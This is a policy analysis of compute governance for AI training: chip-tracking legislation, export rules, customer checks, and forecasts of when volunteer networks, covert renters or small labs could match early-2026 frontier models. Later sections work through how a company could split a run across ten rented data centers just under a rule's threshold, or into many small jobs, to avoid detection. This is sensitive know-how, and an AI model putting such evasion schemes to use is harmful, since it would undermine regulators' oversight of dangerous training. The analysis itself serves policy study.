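The Chip Security Act would require some form of tracking for exported AI chips. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), the tracking could take the form of facility inspections, company attestations or pings. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents chipmakers including Nvidia, called the mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately, "yeah, of course we can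 do this." Nvidia has not confirmed his account.

The version of the Chip Security Act that a House committee passed in March 2026 gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) objects that the bill lets the department choose "periodic" audits instead of pings, and argues that inspections are useful only if they are random or at very short notice. Rehman has no legal training, but the objection is sound. CNAS describes a case in which 2,400 chips reached China after passing inspection in Malaysia. The requirement would also apply only when someone exports or transfers a chip, so it would apparently miss chips already installed abroad.

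The bill is not yet law. *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) reported in July that senators planned to attach it and two other chip bills to the annual defense bill. Huizenga (2026), a proposed amendment to the House's defense bill, would start with a government assessment of possible tracking mechanisms. *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (Political Wire, 2026) reported that on December 3 Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signaled support for a set of chip measures. Two days later, McGuire (2026) predicted in *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* that Congress would probably pass three measures strengthening export controls by the end of the year.

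### Registering clusters and checking customers

The treaty that Scher and colleagues propose would go much further than the cluster reports in the revoked Executive Order 14110, by moving all clusters above a certain size into monitored data centers. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, considers what to do if developers learn to train dangerous models across clusters below that size. Governments could limit the memory of unmonitored clusters or lower the permitted size. But a lower size limit would cover many more owners and make enforcement more intrusive.

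Future chips could provide some of the missing information. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes chips that could securely report how much computation a training run used or which other chips they were connected to. Reports of computation would be more useful against structuring, because a regulator could add them up across sites. CNAS also describes a cap on the number of chips that can share fast connections, which would limit the size of each site but do less to stop sites that rarely exchange data.

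Both CNAS and O'Gara and colleagues discuss offline licensing, in which a chip slows down or stops once it has used up its license. This could let a government end a run without finding it, by not renewing the licenses. However, CNAS warns that companies don't usually design such security features to resist a well-resourced attacker with physical access to the chip. O'Gara and colleagues also list tamper resistance and privacy among the problems that still need research.

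Monitoring only the best data-center chips would affect few people, since those chips made up less than one in 400,000 produced in 2023. But more than half of the machines contributed to Pluralis-8B used gaming cards, and extending monitoring to gaming cards would affect millions of ordinary owners.

Cloud providers already collect data on how much computing their customers use and on their network traffic, according to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*. If providers shared this data through a government program, they could notice a training run split among them. Kryś and colleagues agree that detection will be difficult without such sharing, and they thought in 2025 that work on customer checks was moving too slowly.

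The November 2026 rule is a step forward. In it, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) requires data centers and chip exporters to investigate who directly or indirectly owns or controls their customers, and threatens countries that tolerate evasion with measures such as import restrictions. Morrison Foerster explains that a license may become necessary after the original export if a data center starts selling large amounts of compute to Chinese companies.

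But the rule serves export controls, not compute thresholds, and it doesn't require cloud providers to report an American or European customer who splits a run. It also exempts commercial recommendation systems, such as those used by online shops, so a data center needs to know both who its customer is and what the customer is computing. Morrison Foerster considers the 12 million TPP limit and the method of adding up linked sites to be key issues for public comment, which is open until January 19, 2027.

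The January 2026 rule in the Federal Register also leaves some of the checking to private companies, since exporters must certify that Chinese buyers have adequate security procedures. Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China, is an example of how such checks can fail. According to McGuire, Megaspeed had no customers and no experience running data centers when it became a certified Nvidia cloud provider in November 2023. It ended that year with $5.7 million in cash, then received billions of dollars in financing and spent billions on AI chips. Nvidia reportedly put the company on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025, but other Nvidia customers kept supplying it.

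Jensen Huang has said he did not know at the time that Megaspeed was diverting chips. Investigators still have to establish what Nvidia knew and how many chips went where. McGuire sees the affair as a warning against leaving enforcement to companies.

### Following money and people

An investigator who saw Megaspeed's accounts would have had good reason to ask questions, since few companies with so little money buy billions of dollars' worth of chips. Financial tracing is much less useful against small runs. By Jack Clark's rough estimate, training at the proposed treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP would cost about a million dollars, which would hardly stand out among ordinary cloud bills. CNAS says that someone can set up a shell company in hours or days for a few thousand dollars, while exposing its illegal activities can take years.

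Insiders may be more useful than accounts when a run is small, because even a small team includes people who know what the computers are doing. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which Senators Mike Rounds and Mark Warner introduced in April 2025, would pay people who report export violations a share of the resulting fines. It is not one of the three chip bills that senators planned in July to attach to the defense bill. Because the reward depends on collecting a fine, it would probably work better against a smuggler with assets in the United States than against a foreign government's secret project.

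Governments may also refuse to let foreign inspectors into military data centers. Barnett points to the START treaties, under which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to intrusive monitoring of nuclear sites despite deep distrust. He doubts that today's leaders would accept such inspections for AI, but thinks they might if they feared a catastrophe.

### Is dispersed training a serious policy problem yet?

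Transformer argued in 2025 that spreading a frontier training run across several sites would not hide it from regulators. Compute governance researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz told the publication that only about a dozen companies owned enough computing power to train frontier models, even across several locations. Governments could track those companies' chip purchases wherever the chips ended up. Frontier-scale sites would be too large to hide, and connecting them would require conspicuous construction. Heim and Pilz also expected future models to need much more compute, which would make secret training even harder.

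Transformer cautioned that reinforcement learning needs less communication than pre-training, so developers may be able to use smaller sites with slower connections if they come to rely on it more. Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, said this was highly uncertain.

Barnett is much more worried. He works at MIRI, which favors strict international limits, and he asks whether governments could still stop dangerous AI development if they later decided to. He lists 15 developments that could leave them unable to do so and rates how hard each would be to reverse. Untracked chips and better distributed training would be "difficult" to reverse, while algorithmic progress would be "almost impossible", because nobody can make researchers forget a better method. The developments reinforce one another. More untracked chips make distributed training more dangerous, and better algorithms mean a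 secret run needs fewer chips.

He adds that training is the best point to intervene. A model that takes 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train may run on only a few, and no government could prove to another that it had deleted every copy.

Much of the disagreement arises because the researchers are asking different questions. Heim and Pilz are right that the largest training runs are hard to hide, and the growth of frontier compute supports their view. Barnett is concerned with models above a fixed level of danger, and the compute needed to reach any fixed level keeps falling. If it falls by a factor of 16 in a year, matching a model trained on 29,000 H100s for 100 days might then take only about 1,800 H100s for the same time. Far more than a dozen companies could obtain that many chips.

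Kryś and colleagues think government intervention may be unnecessary if decentralized models stay well behind the frontier and defenses improve in time. They also see benefits in decentralization, such as training on private data without collecting it and preventing a few companies from gaining too much power. Barnett suggests that governments limit how many chips small buyers can purchase directly and steer those buyers to cloud services. This would sacrifice some of those benefits.

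Barnett admits that nobody can say in advance where the point of no return lies, and he concludes that governments should act early. That uncertainty is a weak argument for expensive restrictions, since it would support them equally well at almost any time. It is a better argument for measures that cost little and are hard to introduce later, such as recording who receives each new AI chip. These records would also help enforce existing export controls. A government that waits to start them will have to search for chips that have already changed hands several times.

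## How soon could these methods bring frontier-relevant training within reach?

A volunteer network could match a leading model of early 2026 around 2028 or 2029 if it keeps growing, but it probably won't catch up with the newest models. A company that quietly rents chips at several sites, or a small laboratory with about $10 million, might need one to two and a half years from March 2026 to do the same. A state with its own chip industry could already do it. These dates come from a simple formula with uncertain inputs, so they are more useful for comparing developers than for predicting a year.

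### Matching a model that already exists

Two trends bring an existing model closer to a network's reach. The network's runs get larger, and better algorithms reduce the compute the model needs. The time until they meet is

t = ln(C × P ÷ R) ÷ (ln r + ln g) years

Here C is the compute that a leading developer needed, P is the penalty for training over slow links, and R is the network's largest run so far. Each year, the network's largest run grows by a factor of r and the compute needed falls by a factor of g.

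Covenant-72B, released in March 2026, gives an R of 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP. A reasonable C is 10^26, since Anthropic trained most of its 2026 Claude models with less. The gap is then 208-fold before any penalty. If runs grow 20-fold a year and algorithms improve threefold, the gap shrinks by a factor of 60 a year:

t = ln 208 ÷ ln 60 = 5.34 ÷ 4.09 ≈ 1.3 years

The table shows how the answer changes with other inputs.

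| Growth of runs (r) | Fall in compute needed (g) | Penalty (P) | Years from March 2026 | Date | Size of the run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20× | 3× | None | 1.3 | Mid-2027 | 2.4 × 10^25 |
| 5× | 3× | None | 2.0 | Early 2028 | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| 5× | 3× | 6× | 2.6 | Late 2028 | 3.3 × 10^25 |
| 5× | 16× | 6× | 1.6 | Late 2027 | 6.6 × 10^24 |
| 3× | 3× | 6× | 3.2 | Mid-2029 | 1.7 × 10^25 |
| None | 16× | 2× | 2.2 | Mid-2028 | 4.8 × 10^23 |
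| None | 3× | 2× | 5.5 | Late 2031 | 4.8 × 10^23 |

Training runs over the internet grew 20-fold a year from 2020 to 2025, but only about fivefold a year between INTELLECT-1 and Covenant-72B. The rate of 16 is MIRI's median estimate for catching up with a level somebody has already reached. A sixfold penalty is Epoch AI's extrapolation to 10,000 machines, while a twofold penalty is close to what plain DiLoCo needed with 16 replicas.

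The top row is already out of date. With 20-fold growth, a training run over the internet would have reached about 4.5 × 10^24 FLOP by December 2026, and with fivefold growth it would have reached 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP. Both figures exceed the compute used to train Covenant-72B, which is still the largest known run of this kind. If fivefold growth resumed now, the date in the third row would move from late 2028 to spring 2029.

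Algorithmic progress affects the timing more than the network's growth does. If the compute needed for frontier-relevant training falls 16-fold a year, a network that never grows could do that training in mid-2028. If it falls only threefold a year, a growing network would reach that point a few months later. A government that stopped every volunteer network from expanding would therefore gain less time than it might expect.

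### How reliable are the inputs?

The figure of 10^26 may be too low for the strongest models. In his reply to backslashN, Vladimir Nesov considered the possibility that Anthropic's Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26. With fivefold growth and threefold progress each year, the gap shrinks 15-fold a year, so this higher target would add only five months. His guess of 1.5 × 10^27 for Anthropic's next large run would add a year. Because the gap shrinks so quickly, errors in the target matter less than errors in the growth rates.

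Using the formula also means assuming that the network's methods are as good as the leaders', which they have not been. Covenant-72B scored slightly below LLaMA-2-70B, a 2023 model, using 57 percent as much compute. If algorithmic efficiency tripled each year between the two models, an up-to-date conventional run would have needed only about 5 percent of LLaMA-2-70B's compute, roughly a tenth of what Covenant-72B used. Covenant-72B's dense design and infrequent communication could explain most of that gap. Replacing the sixfold penalty with a tenfold one adds two months in the third row, if the network's methods now improve as fast as everyone else's.

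The network's methods might not improve threefold a year, because the leading companies keep their best methods secret, as Anthropic did when it redacted METR's assessment. If they improved only twofold a year, the estimate in the table's third row would rise from 2.6 years to 3.1.

Slow connections are probably not the main limit at these sizes. Epoch AI calculated that rounding updates to 4 bits and sending only a quarter of the entries would have let INTELLECT-1's connections support a model eight times as large, which would use about 64 times as much compute. Sending updates while computing continues would allow another fourfold increase in compute. Together these steps would allow a run of about 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, close to the size of several runs in the table, although each step reduces quality somewhat and Covenant-72B has already achieved part of the gain.

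Money and chips are harder to find. The run in the third row would cost about $110 million at the rental price of the computing used for Covenant-72B. It would also take more operations than Folding@home could perform in 100 days at its peak speed. Falling chip prices would reduce the cost, but spare chips may become scarcer. Epoch AI expects that the top laboratories may take a much larger share of the world's AI compute within a few years.

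A leading model also takes more than a large number of training operations. When the EU drafted its AI Act, pre-training accounted for 90 to 99 percent of training compute, according to Epoch AI, but developers now rely heavily on distillation, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. A network is well suited to generating attempts for reinforcement learning, but somebody has to design the tasks and check the scoring. Distillation helps the network by letting it copy some of the results without repeating that work. The formula leaves out both effects. A network would probably match leading models' general knowledge well before it matched their skill at long, practical tasks.

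### Catching a frontier that keeps moving

Leading developers are also enlarging their runs. If they share methods with the network, better algorithms help both equally and g drops out. With c as the yearly growth in compute at the frontier, the formula becomes

t = ln(C × P ÷ R) ÷ (ln r − ln c) years

| Growth of network runs | Growth of frontier runs | Years without a penalty | Years with a sixfold penalty |
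|---|---|---|---|
| 20× | 5× | 3.9 | 5.1 |
| 10× | 5× | 7.7 | 10.3 |
| 5× | 5× | Never | Never |
| 5× | 2× | 5.8 | 7.8 |

Epoch AI's own estimate of five and a half years begins from a wider gap, because it compared internet runs with Grok 4.

Even the shortest time in the table is unrealistic. After 3.9 years of fivefold annual growth, a frontier run would take about 5 × 10^28 FLOP. In Epoch AI's most optimistic comparison, a network with as much invested in it as Bitcoin could complete a run of 3 × 10^27 FLOP. That network would have to be sixteen times larger to match the frontier run, and the penalty would make this harder still.

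Secrecy widens the gap too. If the leaders' methods improve sixfold a year and the network's threefold, a network growing 20-fold a year would need 7.7 years instead of 3.9. Some frontier models are also unavailable outside the companies that built them, so a network can't distill them. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that Anthropic had three unreleased models in the second half of 2026. The November model scored 186.3 on the company's capability index, compared with 179.4 for Fable 5.2, its best released model.

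The frontier could slow down, however. Whitfill and colleagues calculated that if growth in compute slows from about 2028, as in OpenAI's spending projections, AI able to complete month-long tasks half the time would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. They assumed that AI systems can't make up for a shortage of compute by doing research themselves. If frontier runs grew only twofold a year while a network's grew fivefold, the network would catch up in six to eight years rather than never.

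A deliberate slowdown would matter more. Anthropic has postponed pre-training its next frontier model by at least six weeks, according to 机器之心, but a delay that short makes little difference to a gap of several years. If the leaders instead stopped at a fixed level of capability, followers would face the easier task in the first table. A pause lasting until 2029 might then be long enough for a network to reach that level, though other developers would reach it earlier.

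### When do others expect compute governance to fail?

Published forecasts range from "maybe already" to "not this decade", partly because they concern different rules.

Epoch AI doubts that decentralized networks will reach the frontier before 2030, which agrees with the moving-frontier calculation. But it also expects them to be not very far behind, and concludes that they limit which models governments can regulate if enforcement depends on finding large data centers. Rules would then keep working for the newest models but stop working for slightly older ones.

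Ansari warns that the physical detectability of frontier training "could erode within a decade" if distributed training continues to scale. The warning is not based on a calculation, and the estimates above fit easily within that timeframe.

Barnett gives no date for his point of no return, but he does describe an endpoint, at which one consumer graphics card is enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model. A card that performs 10^14 operations per second could do about 3 × 10^21 in a year. Starting from a model that needs 10^26, better algorithms would bring the requirement down to that level in

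- about nine years at threefold progress
- less than four years at 16-fold progress
- two and a half years at the 60-fold rate at the top of his range.

The shorter times are hard to believe. Many improvements help large runs more than small ones. In Davidson's hypothetical example, a mixture of experts cuts the compute needed by 10 percent at 10^20 FLOP and by a factor of four at 10^25. A single card would miss much of that benefit, while a network training with 10^25 FLOP would get nearly all of it.

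An earlier CNAS report projected a slower decline. Including the effect of cheaper hardware, it projected that the cost of training a model at a given level of capability would fall about fourfold a year, or 1,000-fold in five years. A model that costs $100 million would then cost $100,000 after five years. At MIRI's median rate, algorithmic improvements alone would produce the same fall in two and a half years.

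Plan A, a proposed framework for slowing AI development, would make algorithmic advances public on the assumption that governments monitor every cluster large enough to use them. After Anthropic's disclosure in December 2026, backslashN took the most pessimistic view and suggested that unmonitored chips might already be enough to use such advances, or soon would be. Another commenter concluded only that secret projects are easier than Plan A assumes, and that a pause therefore couldn't last as long. This narrower conclusion is better supported, because Nesov's lowered estimate for an early Claude Opus 4 model still corresponds to about 25,000 H100s, and few organizations could hide that many. How long a pause could last depends mostly on how fast that number falls.

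In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) were instead concerned that thresholds might cover too many models. They forecast that 103 to 306 models would exceed the EU's 10^25 threshold by the end of 2028. 机器之心 reports that Kaplan thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10^26 operations in one run, even with no limit on the speed of its research. Both could be right, in which case the thresholds would cover hundreds of ordinary models and still miss some of the best.

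### Who could get there first?

The next table applies the same arithmetic to developers with different amounts of compute. It shows how long each would wait, from March 2026, until its compute was enough to match a model that needed 10^26 operations at that date. The calculation holds each developer's supply constant and reduces the compute of dispersed runs to allow for the penalty.

| Developer | Usable compute (FLOP) | Years if g = 3 | Years if g = 16 | Most useful method | Main limit |
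|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State under export controls | 10^26 | 0 | 0 | Better algorithms, domestic chips | Chips for research and users |
| Company renting ten sites in secret | 1.6 × 10^25 | 1.6 | 0.7 | Low-communication training | Customer checks, insiders |
| Company staying under the EU threshold | 10^25 | 2.1 | 0.8 | Better algorithms, distillation | Rules that cover whole companies |
| Small group with $10 million | 7 × 10^24 | 2.4 | 0.9 | Better algorithms, AI agents | Money, access to chips |
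| Volunteer network | 2.4 × 10^23 | 5.5 | 2.2 | Low-communication training, pipelines | Recruiting and paying participants |

If the 16-fold column is right, several of these developers are about to match an early 2026 model, or could have done so already. The 16-fold rate comes from benchmark scores, which developers can raise by training later models for the tests. For practical abilities, the actual times probably fall between those in the two columns.

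The state in the first row is China, which could do such a run in 100 days with about a sixth of the Ascend 910Cs that Huawei reportedly planned to make in 2026. Export controls therefore can't stop China from copying an early 2026 model, though they can still delay its next one.

Low-communication methods matter a great deal to a company that wants to train secretly. The example in the table uses ten data centers with 760 H100s each, just under the number at which the November 2026 rule applies to Chinese customers. In 100 days they could perform 2.6 × 10^25 operations, equivalent to about 1.6 × 10^25 after the penalty for ten replicas. At $2 an hour per chip, the rent would be about $36 million. The company's chances of avoiding the rule depend on whether anyone connects the ten contracts.

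In theory, splitting the work into smaller jobs would make it harder to detect. Ansari cites a RAND analysis in which a developer hides the training of BLOOM, an open model from 2022 that took 5.8 × 10^23 FLOP, by splitting it into 58 jobs of 10^22 FLOP each. Hiding the ten-site run that way would take 2,600 jobs. Each job would need a customer account that looked unrelated to the others, and the machines would have to exchange updates across all the accounts.

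A company that only wants to avoid legal duties has an easier task, because it can train openly in one data center and let better algorithms bring its models under the threshold. According to 凤凰网, Anthropic's Sam McCandlish said an incident involving Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, had already fallen outside the rules because they relied on the 10^26 threshold. Since June 2026, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 for large developers, even though it expects this to affect its own models more than most competitors'. Based on the table's figures, the lower threshold would keep covering models as capable as those of early 2026 for another ten months to two years.

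Small groups may be closer to frontier-relevant training than volunteer networks, although they get less attention in the debate about decentralized training. Ten million dollars would rent 5 million H100-hours at $2 an hour, enough for about 7 × 10^24 operations, with no penalty for slow links. 字母榜's *什么？一个人就能训练大模型，指标还能硬刚K3V4？* (2026) describes a project on about that budget. The American startup Mirendil says that one researcher built Mirendil-Base, a coding model with between 100 and 500 billion parameters, in three and a half months for less than $10 million. AI agents wrote more than 99 percent of the code. The company used only public data and no distillation, and in its own tests the model came close to Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4 on some measures.

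字母榜 doubts that this has lowered the barrier much, with good reason. Mirendil-Base is specialized for code, and the main comparison measured how well it predicts code, not whether it can complete a programming task. It is also the company's first model, so the agents that built it presumably ran on another developer's model. A small group that depends on AI agents for its engineering can move quickly only while a leading developer sells it access.

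Marin, the open project with donated chips, shows how little hardware a small group needs if someone provides it. 虎嗅网's *535B大模型“直播”训练三个月* (2026) puts the planned run at 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP over about three months on 11 of Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 systems. That is 792 chips, few enough to fit in one room. Marin publishes its data, settings, loss curves and failed experiments during training, so its results will help outsiders judge how much capability a known amount of compute now produces.
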